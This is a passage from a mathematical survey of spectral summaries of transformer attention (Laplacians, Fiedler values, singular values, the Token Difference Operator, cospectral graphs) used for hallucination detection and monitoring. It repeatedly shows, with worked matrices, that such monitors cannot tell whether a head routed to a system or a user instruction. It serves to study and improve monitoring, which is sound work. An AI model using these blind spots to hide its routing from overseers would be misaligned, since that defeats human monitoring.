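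More recent Cheeger inequalities have the same limitation. In *Singular values versus expansion in directed and undirected graphs*, Ruotolo and Vadhan prove one for graphs in which every node receives as much edge weight as it sends. A causal head satisfies that condition only if each token attends to itself alone. In *Cheeger Inequalities for Directed Graphs and Hypergraphs Using Reweighted Eigenvalues*, Lau, Tung and Wang (2022) choose new edge weights that maximize the second eigenvalue, but reweighting cannot create an edge from an earlier token to a later one.

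### Random restarts

Web search had a similar problem, since many groups of pages have links leading in but none leading out. PageRank, the ranking method behind Google's original search engine, solves this with restarts, in which the walker jumps to a random page with some fixed probability at each step. Every page can then reach every other, so φ is positive everywhere and Chung's formula works. Vigna notes in *TruRank* that as the restart probability approaches zero, pages in the web's core very likely get a rank of zero. Erel and colleagues recommend restarts for attention too.

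The result depends on the restart rate. For "the cat sat", the stationary distribution and Chung's λ are:

| Restart rate | φ(the) | φ(cat) | φ(sat) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.987 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.507 |
| **15%** | 0.825 | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.571 |
| **50%** | 0.549 | 0.266 | 0.185 | 0.738 |

At a restart rate of 100%, the walk ignores attention and λ is 1 for every head. Most users of PageRank keep the original 15%, but Boldi, Santini and Vigna's *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* calls the choice "eminently empirical", and no property of attention favors that rate.

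Even as the restart rate shrinks towards zero, the limit still depends on where the restarts land. It is about 0.50 if they land on all three tokens equally and 0.41 if they all land on "sat". *Graph Convolution Networks with Global Random Walk for Directionality and Heterophily* (2021) uses another rule, in which the walker jumps to nodes with similar features.

The restart rate also controls how much information about direction the Laplacian keeps. Tong, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Digraph Inception Convolutional Networks*, use restarts only to estimate φ and put the original walk into Chung's formula. They prove that as the restart rate approaches 1, the result becomes I − ½ (P + Pᵀ), which averages the two directions. A low rate keeps more information about direction, but in a causal graph it also brings back the near-zero probabilities that caused the original problem.

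The eigenvalues of the attention matrix carry no new information after restarts are added. Langville and Meyer proved that restarts leave the eigenvalue 1 unchanged and multiply the others by one minus the restart rate, and *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix* (2004) gives another proof. With a 15% restart rate, the eigenvalues for "the cat sat" go from 1, 0.4 and 0.2 to 1, 0.34 and 0.17, where the last two are still self-attention weights, multiplied by 0.85.

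Chung's λ contains information beyond the walk's eigenvalues. Chung states upper and lower limits for λ in terms of those eigenvalues, and in this example both limits equal 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, but the actual λ is 0.571. The upper limit always holds, but the lower one fails for matrices as lopsided as this one, so a monitor cannot replace λ with a formula based on how much each token attends to itself.

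Even so, λ barely reflects the difference in routing between the four-token matrices A and A′, in which tokens 3 and 4 swap how much they attend to the system instruction (token 1) and the user instruction (token 2). The PageRank vector is identical for A and A′ at every restart rate. At a 15% restart rate, Chung's λ is 0.544 for A and 0.550 for A′, a far smaller difference than the table shows between restart rates.

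Another option is to measure what the walk does before it ends. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024), a paper on reducing hallucinations, runs the walk forward through the text to an added absorbing state and uses the probability that it visits each token on the way. If the walk instead runs backwards and token 1 is the absorbing state, a walk starting on token 4 visits the user instruction with probability 0.625 under A and 0.375 under A′, which directly reflects the change in routing. But these probabilities form a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, so they explain the attention matrix without compressing it much, and the head itself computes only the first step of the walk.

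### The magnetic Laplacian

The magnetic Laplacian needs no stationary distribution. It averages the weights in the two directions and stores each edge's direction as an angle. An edge from u to v with averaged weight w gives the entry −w·e^(iθ) in row u, column v and −w·e^(−iθ) in row v, column u, where the user chooses the angle θ. Each diagonal entry is the total averaged weight of the node's edges, excluding its self-loop. Transposing the matrix and flipping the sign of every angle gives the same matrix, so its eigenvalues are real. The name comes from physics, where a magnetic field shifts the phase of a charged particle in the same way.

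The eigenvalues depend on the angles only through their totals around closed loops. The loop from "sat" to "cat" to "the" and back to "sat" follows two edges forwards and one backwards, so its total is 2θ − θ = θ. If every loop's total were zero, the angles would not affect the spectrum.

In causal attention every edge points to an earlier token, so the angles are the same for every head and every text of a given length, and they carry no information about what the head did. They do make the spectrum depend on token order, which is enough to distinguish A from A′. With θ at a quarter turn, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.076 for A and 0.092 for A′.

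This separation also depends on θ. When θ is zero or a half turn, all the matrix entries are real and the two spectra coincide. The eigenvalues are also harder to interpret. The smallest is generally above zero, and the second-smallest no longer measures connectivity, so the usual Cheeger inequality doesn't apply. A monitor could tell from the values 0.076 and 0.092 that two heads route differently, but it couldn't tell from either value which instruction the head followed.

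### Symmetrisation

The simplest way to handle the direction of attention is to average the attention matrix A with its transpose, W = ½ (A + Aᵀ), and treat the result as an undirected graph. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses this method to look for invalid mathematical proofs. The graph's Laplacian is D − W, where D is the degree matrix, and the Fiedler value is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue.

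Tong and colleagues object that symmetrising throws away direction. It does when edges can run both ways, since an average of 0.5 could come from weights of 1 and 0 or from two weights of 0.5. But in causal attention one of the two weights is always zero, so if the order of the tokens is known, doubling an entry of W below the diagonal gives back the original weight.

For "the cat sat", W is:

| | the | cat | sat |
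|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| **cat** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| **sat** | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Doubling the three entries of W below the diagonal gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and the diagonal already holds the self-attention weights. Those weights cancel out of the Laplacian D − W, but each row of A sums to 1, so the whole attention matrix can still be recovered from the Laplacian.

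Noël also averages all the heads of a layer into one graph, which does lose information. Two heads that give a token attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two heads that both give it 0.5.

The other loss comes from keeping only the eigenvalues. For the four-token pair, the symmetrised edge weights are:

| Edge between | From A | From A′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens 1 and 2** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
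| **Tokens 1 and 3** | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Tokens 2 and 3** | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Tokens 1 and 4** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Tokens 2 and 4** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Tokens 3 and 4** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Swapping the names of tokens 1 and 2 turns one column into the other. In both graphs, the edge weights total 0.65 for each of tokens 1 and 2, 0.45 for token 3 and 0.35 for token 4. The two Laplacians are therefore the same matrix with the first two rows and the first two columns swapped. Swapping the first two entries of an eigenvector of one gives an eigenvector of the other with the same eigenvalue. Both spectra are therefore 0, 0.414, 0.716 and 0.970, with a Fiedler value of 0.414.

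A monitor with the full Laplacian and the token order could tell exactly which instruction token 4 attended to, but it could not tell this from the complete list of eigenvalues alone. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the Laplacian has 499,500 free weights but only 999 non-zero eigenvalues.

This exact tie holds for the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W. Noël also examines a normalised version, which divides each entry of W by the square root of the product of the two tokens' degrees. If the degrees include each token's weight on itself, this version depends on self-attention, whereas D − W does not. Token 1's weight on itself is 1 and token 2's is 0.4, so they are no longer interchangeable. The second-smallest eigenvalue is then 0.546 for A and 0.597 for A′. As with the magnetic Laplacian, a monitor can't tell from these values how A and A′ differ.

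### What the Fiedler value certifies

Suppose each token is assigned a number so that the numbers average to zero and their squares sum to 1. Each edge contributes its weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The Fiedler value is the smallest possible total of these contributions. It is low when a graph falls into two weakly connected halves, because the tokens in one half can all share a positive number and those in the other a negative number, so that only the weak connections between the halves add to the total.

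*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) applies this to hidden states. If tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar hidden states and the Fiedler value is high, all the tokens' hidden states must be similar. If the value is low, they may differ greatly between the two halves of the graph.

The Cheeger inequality makes the link to bottlenecks exact. Its usual form concerns the normalised Laplacian, which is what Chung's formula gives for an undirected graph. The conductance of a split is the edge weight crossing it divided by the total degree of the smaller side. If φ now stands for the lowest conductance of any split and λ for the second-smallest normalised eigenvalue, then

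λ/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ).

Finding φ exactly is NP-hard, as Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) note in *Self-Attention as Transport*, so it is impractical for long texts. Standard software can compute λ, however. For A, λ is 0.546, so every split has a conductance of at least 0.27. The split with the lowest conductance, 0.35, puts tokens 1 and 3 on one side. Similar bounds hold for the unnormalised Fiedler value, but they use numbers of tokens instead of total degrees, and the lower bound also depends on the largest degree.

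Suppose a head almost disconnects an answer from a document. Tokens 1 and 2 are the document, and token 2 splits its attention equally between token 1 and itself. Tokens 3 and 4 are the answer, and each gives 1% of its attention to each document token. Token 3 gives the other 98% to itself, and token 4 splits its other 98% equally between token 3 and itself.

After symmetrisation, each of the four edges between document and answer has a weight of 0.005, for a total of 0.02. Giving the document tokens ½ and the answer tokens −½ produces an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.02. The other non-zero eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0.51, so the Fiedler value is 0.02. The normalised eigenvalue is also about 0.020, so the lowest conductance of any split is between 0.010 and 0.20. The split between document and answer has the lowest conductance, 0.0101.

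A value this low means that some group of tokens is nearly cut off, but it doesn't identify the group. Suppose the first three tokens attend as they do in A, while token 4 gives 1% of its attention to each of them and 97% to itself. The Fiedler value is again exactly 0.02, but the bottleneck now isolates only token 4, and token 3 may be making good use of the document. A monitor that also keeps the eigenvector can locate the bottleneck.

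A bottleneck may also be normal. Dahlem and colleagues represent each token as two nodes, one that attends and one that is attended to. In this graph, if a head spreads attention evenly over all visible tokens, every split between earlier and later text has a conductance of at least 1/5, however long the text is. If each token attends only to a fixed window of recent tokens, only the few tokens near a split can attend across it, so conductance falls as the text grows, in proportion to the window's width divided by the text's length. A head that tracks nearby grammar could therefore score as a severe bottleneck while working normally.

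High unnormalised Fiedler values are even harder to interpret. Under the causal mask, no other token attends to the last one, so the last token's total edge weight is half the attention it gives to earlier tokens, and therefore at most 0.5. In a text of n tokens, the Fiedler value cannot exceed n/(n − 1) times that weight, so its upper limit in long texts is just above 0.5. Averaging heads doesn't raise this limit.

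Two opposite kinds of head reach exactly 0.5. In a perfect attention sink, which softmax can approach but not reach, every later token attends only to the first token. In the other kind, every token attends equally to all the tokens the causal mask allows. The largest eigenvalue does distinguish them, since at 1,000 tokens it is 500 for the sink and about 3.5 for even attention.

Some published figures exceed this limit. Noël's 2025 paper defines the Fiedler value with the unnormalised Laplacian, which under a causal mask allows at most 0.75 for three tokens and less for longer texts. Yet the paper reports averages of 0.76 to 0.78 in the final layer of three GPT-2 models on factual statements. The code probably normalised the Laplacian or rescaled the attention weights. Normalisation changes which heads look alike, so a threshold from one study cannot be carried over to another until it is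 clear which matrix each study used.

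## Singular values: how much is routed, but not which way

A Laplacian describes walks and splits on the attention graph. Singular values are closer to what a head does, because they describe a single application of its attention matrix A. One coordinate of the value vectors, taken across all tokens, forms a vector f with one number per token. The head turns f into Af, where each token's number is a weighted average of the numbers at the tokens it attends to.

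### One step against many

Eigenvalues can mislead about a single step, because a matrix can lengthen a vector even when none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 in magnitude. In a two-token text where the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to itself, the attention matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, but it sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.9), which is about 1.35 times as long.

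The growth is possible because the eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (0, 1), are not perpendicular. The vector (1, 0) is the first minus the second, so the two partly cancel. One step leaves (1, 1) unchanged and shrinks (0, 1) to a tenth of its length, which removes most of the cancellation and leaves a longer vector. This can't happen in a normal matrix, whose eigenvectors can always be chosen perpendicular. The singular values of this matrix are 1.35 and 0.07, and the larger one is the greatest factor by which one step can stretch a vector.

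The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which Dahlem and colleagues use for another purpose, is more extreme. Both its eigenvalues are 0, yet it moves the first token's number to the second token at full strength. Only a second application gives zero. (A softmax head can't produce this matrix, since its first row sums to 0, but it isolates the part of a head that moves information.)

Singular values also distinguish the four-token matrices A and A′, which have the same self-attention weights and sink scores but swap how much tokens 3 and 4 attend to the system and user instructions.

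| | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.351 | 0.555 | 0.207 | 0.155 |
| **A′** | 1.341 | 0.556 | 0.284 | 0.113 |

The difference is easy to check by hand. Each entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two rows of A, and the squares of these entries add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. That sum is 3.4296 for A and 3.3336 for A′.

Some summaries of the singular values are still the same for both matrices. Their squares sum to 2.2 in each case, because they have the same total as the squared attention weights, which the swap only rearranges. Their product is 0.024 in each case, because it equals the absolute value of the determinant, which the swap doesn't change. A detector needs more than these two summaries to tell the heads apart.

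Singular values depend on A only through the dot products between its rows, so they measure how much the tokens' attention patterns overlap. A monitor could see from the table that the patterns overlap differently in A and A′, but a third singular value of 0.284 instead of 0.207 doesn't reveal which instruction token 4 attended to.

### What a sink does to singular values

Viganò and colleagues found that ordinary singular values also have a bias. The rows of an attention matrix A sum to 1, so A leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, and its largest singular value is at least 1. They prove that it equals 1 only if the columns also sum to 1. In a causal head, this requires every token to attend only to itself, so any causal head that moves information between tokens has a largest singular value above 1.

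Attention sinks push the largest singular value much higher. In a pure sink over n tokens, every row of A is (1, 0, …, 0). This matrix sends the vector (1, 0, …, 0) to (1, 1, …, 1), whose squared length is n, and it sends every perpendicular vector to zero. The largest singular value is therefore √n, or about 31.6 at 1,000 tokens, and the rest are 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens has a largest singular value below 2, by Hardy's inequality, a classical result on averages.

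The squared singular values of an attention matrix over n tokens add up to at most n, because each token's attention weights sum to 1. With a strong sink, one squared singular value can account for most of that sum. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, every token after the first gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself. The largest squared singular value is about 810, and 998 of the others are 0.01. Most summaries would make this head look like a pure sink, although every token still passes on at least a tenth of its own content.

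### The Token Difference Operator

Viganò and colleagues remove this bias by changing how they measure length. In the output, all tokens count equally, with weight 1/n. In the input, token j has weight μⱼ, the sum of its column in A divided by n, so a token counts in proportion to the attention it receives. The squared gain of the head on a vector f is then

(1/n) Σᵢ (Af)ᵢ² / Σⱼ μⱼfⱼ².

With Ω as the diagonal matrix of the weights μⱼ, the Token Difference Operator is

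D = (1/n) Ω⁻¹AᵀA.

Its eigenvalues are the squared gains along the head's principal directions under the new measure.

None of these gains can exceed 1. Each entry of Af is a weighted average of entries of f, and the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. Averaging this inequality over all tokens shows that the numerator is no larger than the denominator. A constant f has a gain of exactly 1 because averaging equal numbers leaves them unchanged. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1 for every head and carries no information. The second-largest, λ₂, is the largest squared gain for vectors whose μ-weighted mean is zero, so it measures how much of the variation between tokens can remain after the step.

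The same reasoning splits the head's output into two parts. Every token receives m, the μ-weighted mean of the value vectors, plus a part that depends on which tokens it attends to. Viganò and colleagues call the second part routed, and prove that its root-mean-square size is at most √λ₂ times the size of the value vectors' μ-weighted deviations from m.

For "the cat sat", the columns of A sum to 1.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so the weights μ are 0.633, 0.3 and 0.067. With the earlier value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mean m is (0.7, 0.367). Subtracting m from the head's outputs (1, 0), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7) leaves the routed parts (0.3, −0.367), (−0.1, 0.033) and (−0.2, 0.333). These parts retain 29% of the squared variation in the value vectors. The operator's eigenvalues are 1, 0.368 and 0.051, so no choice of value vectors could retain more than 36.8%.

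Viganò and colleagues use the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/(nΣλ²), to measure how many directions survive. It is 1/n if only one eigenvalue is non-zero and 1 if all n are equal. For the 1,000-token head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, the ordinary squared singular values have a participation ratio of 0.001, the same as for a pure sink. The Token Difference Operator has a participation ratio of 0.93, because it has one eigenvalue of 1, 998 eigenvalues of 0.1 and one near 0.

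That correction is useful, but the participation ratio measures how much of the variation among tokens gets through the head, whether or not it moves between positions, so calling this "routing" overstates it. In this example, all the surviving variation comes from tokens attending to themselves. A head in which every token attends only to itself has a participation ratio of exactly 1, even though it moves no information between tokens. Rescaling the eigenvalues doesn't change the ratio, so a monitor also needs λ₂ to measure how strongly the variation gets through.

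For the four-token pair, λ₂ is 0.388 for A and 0.304 for A′. The reweighted spectrum separates the two matrices more clearly than the ordinary largest singular value does.

### Sinks and output dimensionality in real heads

Viganò and colleagues compared these measures across the heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B on 200 inputs. Attention entropy, the log-determinant behind AttentionScore and the participation ratio of ordinary singular values all depended on the head's sink score, with rank correlations between 0.5 and 1. Measures from the Token Difference Operator depended on it much less and more closely tracked the spectral entropy of the head's output, which measures how many directions the output vectors occupy. The pattern was similar in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-7B.

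The participation ratio need not match the dimensionality of the head's output, because the output also depends on the value vectors. One head in their examples copies tokens and has a high participation ratio, but its output occupies few directions.

The entropy of the Laplacian's diagonal, a statistic taken from LapEigvals, depended least on sinks. This is compatible with the finding of Binkowski and colleagues that each LapEigvals eigenvalue equals a sink score minus a self-attention weight. Their formula applies to individual tokens within a head, while the correlation compares one number per head across many heads. The entropy also depends only on how evenly the total is divided among the entries, not on their overall size. In addition, subtracting self-attention brings the eigenvalue of a strong first-token sink close to 0, so the strongest sink in the head contributes almost nothing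 to the list of eigenvalues. The weak correlation doesn't show that the LapEigvals detector ignores sinks, because the detector uses the largest eigenvalues themselves and not their entropy.

### An uncertainty estimator

Viganò and colleagues built an estimator, SAUQ, on the idea that a model is less reliable when its heads let through less variation. It needs no labelled examples and only one generated answer. In each layer of the middle third of the model, it picks the head with the highest participation ratio among the generated tokens, using ordinary singular values because they are cheaper. At each new token it computes the participation ratio s of that head's Token Difference Operator over the whole text so far, and updates a running confidence c:

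new c = 0.2 × p + 0.8 × s × old c,

where p is the probability the model gave the token it produced. If p is 0.9 and the old confidence is 0.8, the new confidence is 0.76 for s = 0.9 but 0.24 for s = 0.1. The estimator averages the logarithm of c over the answer to obtain an uncertainty score for each layer, and reports the highest. The update rule comes from an earlier method, RAUQ, which uses attention to the previous token in place of s.

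They scored the estimators by how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a user discards the most uncertain ones. On this scale, 0 matches random discarding and 1 matches a perfect ordering. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over four question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, were:

| Estimator | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| **SAUQ** | 0.383 | 0.507 |
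| **Same rule with LapEigvals** | 0.328 | 0.410 |
| **Same rule with the log-determinant** | 0.328 | 0.417 |
| **RAUQ** | 0.368 | 0.414 |
| **Perplexity** | 0.296 | 0.456 |
| **Comparison of ten sampled answers (best method)** | 0.421 | 0.386 |

The first four rows share an update rule, so differences between them mostly reflect the choice of attention signal. Reweighting also matters within SAUQ, where the summarisation score falls to 0.420 when all input tokens get equal weight. On question answering, however, weights based only on token position scored 0.403, better than the attention-based weights.

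About half of SAUQ's summarisation gain over RAUQ comes from differences in output length. The average gain falls from 0.093 to 0.046 when Viganò and colleagues compare outputs of similar length. Most of the gain disappears on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, but some of it remains on XSum, a set of news articles. On XSum it grows from 0.025 for the shortest quarter of inputs to 0.170 for the longest, which fits the claim that the signal helps most with long contexts. But even on XSum, SAUQ's score of 0.42 is practically equal to perplexity's 0.41, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

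The advantage also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAUQ scored 0.358 on summarisation, above RAUQ's 0.332 but below perplexity's 0.381. On question answering, it scored below RAUQ. Viganò and colleagues suggest that weaker sinks in Qwen leave less bias to correct, which is plausible but untested.

In a separate test with labelled answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B, they trained a classifier on the operator's 16 largest eigenvalues per head. The classifier beat LapEigvals on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.845 against 0.810), tied with it on school mathematics problems, and lost to it on CoQA and TriviaQA. The operator's spectrum evidently carries some information about errors, but removing the sink bias doesn't make it a better detector on every dataset.

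### A floor for even attention

Dahlem and colleagues derive the same spectrum from graph theory. They divide each column of A by the square root of its sum and call the result M. MᵀM has the same eigenvalues as the Token Difference Operator, so the singular values of M are the square roots of those eigenvalues. The largest singular value is 1, and the second, σ₂, is √λ₂.

Their graph gives each token two nodes, one as a reader and one as a token that others read. By the Cheeger inequality, a σ₂ near 1 guarantees a bottleneck in this graph. They also give a lower bound of 1/5 on the conductance of any split between earlier and later text when attention is spread evenly, which follows from adding up the graph's edge weights.

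Suppose the split comes after token t in a text of n tokens. Token i gives weight 1/i to each token it can see, so every reader after the split gives t/i of its attention to the early text. No early reader can attend to the later text. The crossing weight is therefore tu, where

u = 1/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 2) + … + 1/n.

The early readers have a total degree of t, because each row sums to 1. The early tokens being read receive t from early readers and tu from later ones. The total degree of the early side is therefore t(2 + u), out of 2n for the whole graph.

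Conductance divides the crossing weight by the smaller side's degree, so it is at least tu/t(2 + u) = u/(2 + u). If the split falls in the first half of the text, u has at least n/2 terms, each no smaller than 1/n. It is therefore at least ½, which makes the conductance at least ½ ÷ 2½ = 1/5. For a split in the second half, u is at least (n − t)/n. Putting this into the exact formula for the case where the later side is smaller, tu/(2n − t(2 + u)), again gives at least 1/5. (If the early side is still the smaller one, the split can't be in the second half.)

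The lowest conductance stays slightly above the floor. With three tokens, it is 5/17, or about 0.29, at the split after the first token. In very long texts, it approaches 0.364, at a split about 32% of the way through. The proof covers only splits between earlier and later text, so some other grouping of the tokens may have a lower conductance.

Real heads often fall below 1/5 and work normally. On texts from hallucination benchmarks, Dahlem and colleagues counted each head on each text as one case and found a split below 1/5 in 18–19% of cases for GPT-2, 45–63% for Pythia-160M and 80–82% for the decoder of Flan-T5. A threshold of 1/5 would therefore flag most of Flan-T5's heads without indicating whether the text contained an error. Low conductance is also not always the bad sign. In their length-controlled tests, hallucinated answers tended towards low conductance on one benchmark and high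 conductance on another.

### The orientation-blindness theorem

Conductance and singular values measure how much a head can carry, but Dahlem and colleagues prove that these measures can't show the direction. Their theorem applies to any square matrix M and any number F that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ). Any such F is the same for M and its transpose.

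They prove the first case with a larger matrix built from M and Mᵀ, but a shorter argument is enough. The squared singular values of M are the eigenvalues of MᵀM, and those of Mᵀ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ. Suppose MᵀMx = σ²x for some non-zero x and positive σ. Multiplying both sides by M gives

MMᵀ(Mx) = σ²(Mx),

and Mx is not zero, so σ² is an eigenvalue of MMᵀ too. Independent vectors x give independent vectors Mx, and the argument works equally well in reverse, so each positive value appears equally often in both lists. Both matrices have the same size, so the number of zeros also matches. The second case is immediate, because transposing M only swaps the two terms in M + Mᵀ.

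The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) routes information from token 1 to token 2, while its transpose, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), routes it from token 2 to token 1. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0 and the same symmetric part, so neither property distinguishes the two directions.

Dahlem and colleagues also limit how much direction any other smooth summary can detect. Call the difference ½(M − Mᵀ) the antisymmetric part of M, and measure a matrix's size by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose F never changes by more than L times the size of the change in M. Since M and Mᵀ differ by exactly twice the antisymmetric part,

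|F(M) − F(Mᵀ)| ≤ 2L × (size of the antisymmetric part).

The asymmetry coefficient, G, is the size of the antisymmetric part of M divided by the size of M. With L and the size of M fixed, a small G means that no such summary can be very sensitive to direction. A summary can still be insensitive to direction when G is large. G is the same for M and Mᵀ, so it measures how asymmetric a matrix is but not the direction of the asymmetry.

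In a causal head, G turns out to be another measure of self-attention. The mask puts a zero opposite every weight below the diagonal, so the antisymmetric part contains half of each such weight, once with each sign. It follows that

G² = ½ × (1 − d),

where d is the diagonal's share of the sum of the squared entries of M. G is 0 if every token attends only to itself, and it can't exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Dahlem and colleagues report values of about 0.5 to 0.65 for Pythia, which puts 50% to 85% of the squared entries off the diagonal. For the four-token pair, G is 0.418 for A and 0.422 for A′, so it barely registers the change of routing.

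Before the mask and softmax, every pair of tokens has a score in each direction, so the scores contain more independent information about direction. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split these scores into an antisymmetric part, which they associate with moving information between positions, and a symmetric part, which scales mutual relevance. In 1,776 heads from five pretrained transformers, the antisymmetric part had low rank, well below what the heads' weights allow. A few numbers per head might therefore describe it well, but a monitor would have to record the raw scores to compute them.

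### Does the theorem cover LapEigvals?

Binkowski and colleagues define LapEigvals without any symmetrisation. Its degree matrix comes from the columns of A, and transposing A replaces those columns with its rows, which always sum to 1. Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the orientation-blind detectors because they say it uses the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph, which doesn't match that definition.

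For "the cat sat", the LapEigvals eigenvalues are −0.367, 0.05 and 0. Applying the same definition to the transpose of the attention matrix A gives 0, 0.1 and 0.133, so the eigenvalues depend on the direction of attention. They would agree only if the degree matrix stayed fixed while A was transposed, but that would retain the directional information from A's original column sums.

The theorem's conclusion does hold for AttentionScore, because transposing a matrix does not change its diagonal. It also holds for the symmetrised Laplacians that Noël uses. The case of A and A′ is the better objection to LapEigvals, because it applies to the method exactly as defined.

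### What is left to confuse in a causal model

The theorem limits a monitor less when the model is causal, because a monitor that has the token order can tell which way information flows without the spectrum. Transposing a causal attention matrix would put weights above the diagonal, where the mask sets them to zero. If a document comes before an answer, attention can carry information from the document to the answer, but not in the other direction.

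Even with a causal mask, a token that many others attend to can be confused with a token that attends to many others, because transposing a causal matrix and then reversing the token order puts the weights back on or below the diagonal. Two heads on a four-token text illustrate these patterns. In the first, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each give 0.3 of their attention to token 1 and 0.7 to themselves. In the second, token 4 gives 0.3 to each of the other three tokens and 0.1 to itself, while the first three attend only to themselves.

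Both are valid causal heads. After symmetrisation, each graph has three edges of weight 0.15 that meet at a single token, so both unnormalised Laplacians have eigenvalues 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6. A monitor with only these numbers couldn't tell whether one early token influenced everything after it or the last token gathered information from the whole text. The first pattern might come from an instruction that shapes a whole answer, and the second from an ordinary summary.

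The two heads have the same singular values only when the diagonals are set to zero, leaving just the attention that tokens give to each other. Both heads then have singular values 0.52, 0, 0 and 0. The full matrices have different singular values because each row must sum to 1, so any attention a token doesn't give to others stays on the diagonal. The squared singular values sum to 2.74 for the first head and 3.28 for the second. LapEigvals also separates the heads, because token 1 receives more attention in the first.

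This confusion does not arise for strong sinks, because a token can receive attention from every later token but can give no more than 1 in total. In a 1,000-token text where every later token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first, the first token receives about 899 from the others, far more than any single reader could give. Only a token that receives at most 1 in total from the others can have a reader as its exact counterpart.

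The four-token pair is different because A′ is not the transpose of A and their singular values differ. But a monitor has no label connecting any of those values to the system or user instruction.

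## Permutation invariance: what every spectrum forgets

Like singular values, eigenvalues do not record which token is which, because reordering the rows and columns of a matrix together leaves them unchanged. Many other changes, which no reordering could produce, also preserve the eigenvalues, so a spectrum loses more information than the tokens' identities.

### Reordering and rotation

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries, and PMPᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. If x is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, then

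(PMPᵀ)(Px) = PM(PᵀP)x = PMx = λ(Px),

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The reordered matrix has the same eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is x in the new order. Undoing the reordering gives the converse, so the two lists of eigenvalues agree.

Graph theorists want permutation invariance because they number nodes arbitrarily. But the order of tokens in a text matters, because it separates a document from an answer and a developer's instruction from a user's.

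The proof uses only the fact that PᵀP is the identity. This is true of every orthogonal matrix Q, so QMQᵀ always has the same eigenvalues as M. Orthogonal matrices include all rotations and reflections. A text has finitely many reorderings, but there is a continuous range of rotations, and most of them blend tokens together instead of reordering them. Conversely, if two symmetric matrices have the same eigenvalues, some orthogonal matrix turns one into the other, because orthogonal matrices can turn both into the same diagonal matrix.

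Even more transformations leave singular values unchanged, since M can be multiplied by different orthogonal matrices on the left and right. For example, shuffling the rows of an attention matrix but not its columns would give each token's attention pattern to some other token without changing any singular value.

### Cospectral graphs

Two graphs are cospectral if they have the same eigenvalues but reordering the nodes of one cannot produce the other. The eigenvalues are usually those of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The online reference MathWorld gives the smallest example. One graph is a star, with a central node connected to four others, and the other is a square plus an isolated point. Both have eigenvalues −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2.

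The squares of these eigenvalues add up to 8, which is twice the number of edges in either graph. But only the star is connected, so the adjacency spectrum doesn't show whether a graph is connected. The Laplacian spectrum does. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5 for the star, and 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4 for the square and point, so the Fiedler value is 1 for the star and 0 for the square and point.

Different graphs can also share a Laplacian spectrum, even when they have different numbers of triangles. *Enumeration of Cospectral Graphs with Respect to the Average Flow Matrix* (Waheed and Azam, 2026) collects the counts for all 11,716,571 connected graphs with ten nodes. About 21% share their adjacency spectrum with another graph, and about 12% share their Laplacian spectrum. Several spectra together are far more informative than any one of them, since only 10,124 graphs (less than 0.1%) match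 another graph on all four of the spectra compared, which are those of the adjacency matrix, the Laplacian and two variants of the Laplacian.

Some cospectral pairs look uncomfortably like a change of routing. If a graph has an even number of nodes, all with the same number of neighbours, and a new node is connected to exactly half of them, moving the new node's edges to the other half leaves the adjacency spectrum unchanged. This is a case of Godsil–McKay switching, a standard way to construct cospectral graphs. The spectrum stays the same because a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix turns one adjacency matrix into the other. The matrix replaces the number on each old node with twice the average over the old nodes minus that number. If the new node's neighbours have the number 1 and the other old nodes 0, the average is ½, so the matrix swaps the 1s and 0s. The change of basis preserves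 the connections among the old nodes because they all started with the same number of neighbours.

Schwenk proved in 1973 that the share of trees (connected graphs without cycles) that have a cospectral partner approaches 100% as the trees grow, as recounted in *Exponentially many graphs are determined by their spectrum* (Koval and Kwan, 2024). For graphs of all kinds, van Dam and Haemers conjectured the opposite in 2003, that the spectrum identifies almost all large graphs. About 80% of graphs with 12 nodes have no cospectral partner, according to *Contributions in Algebraic Graph Theory* (2026).

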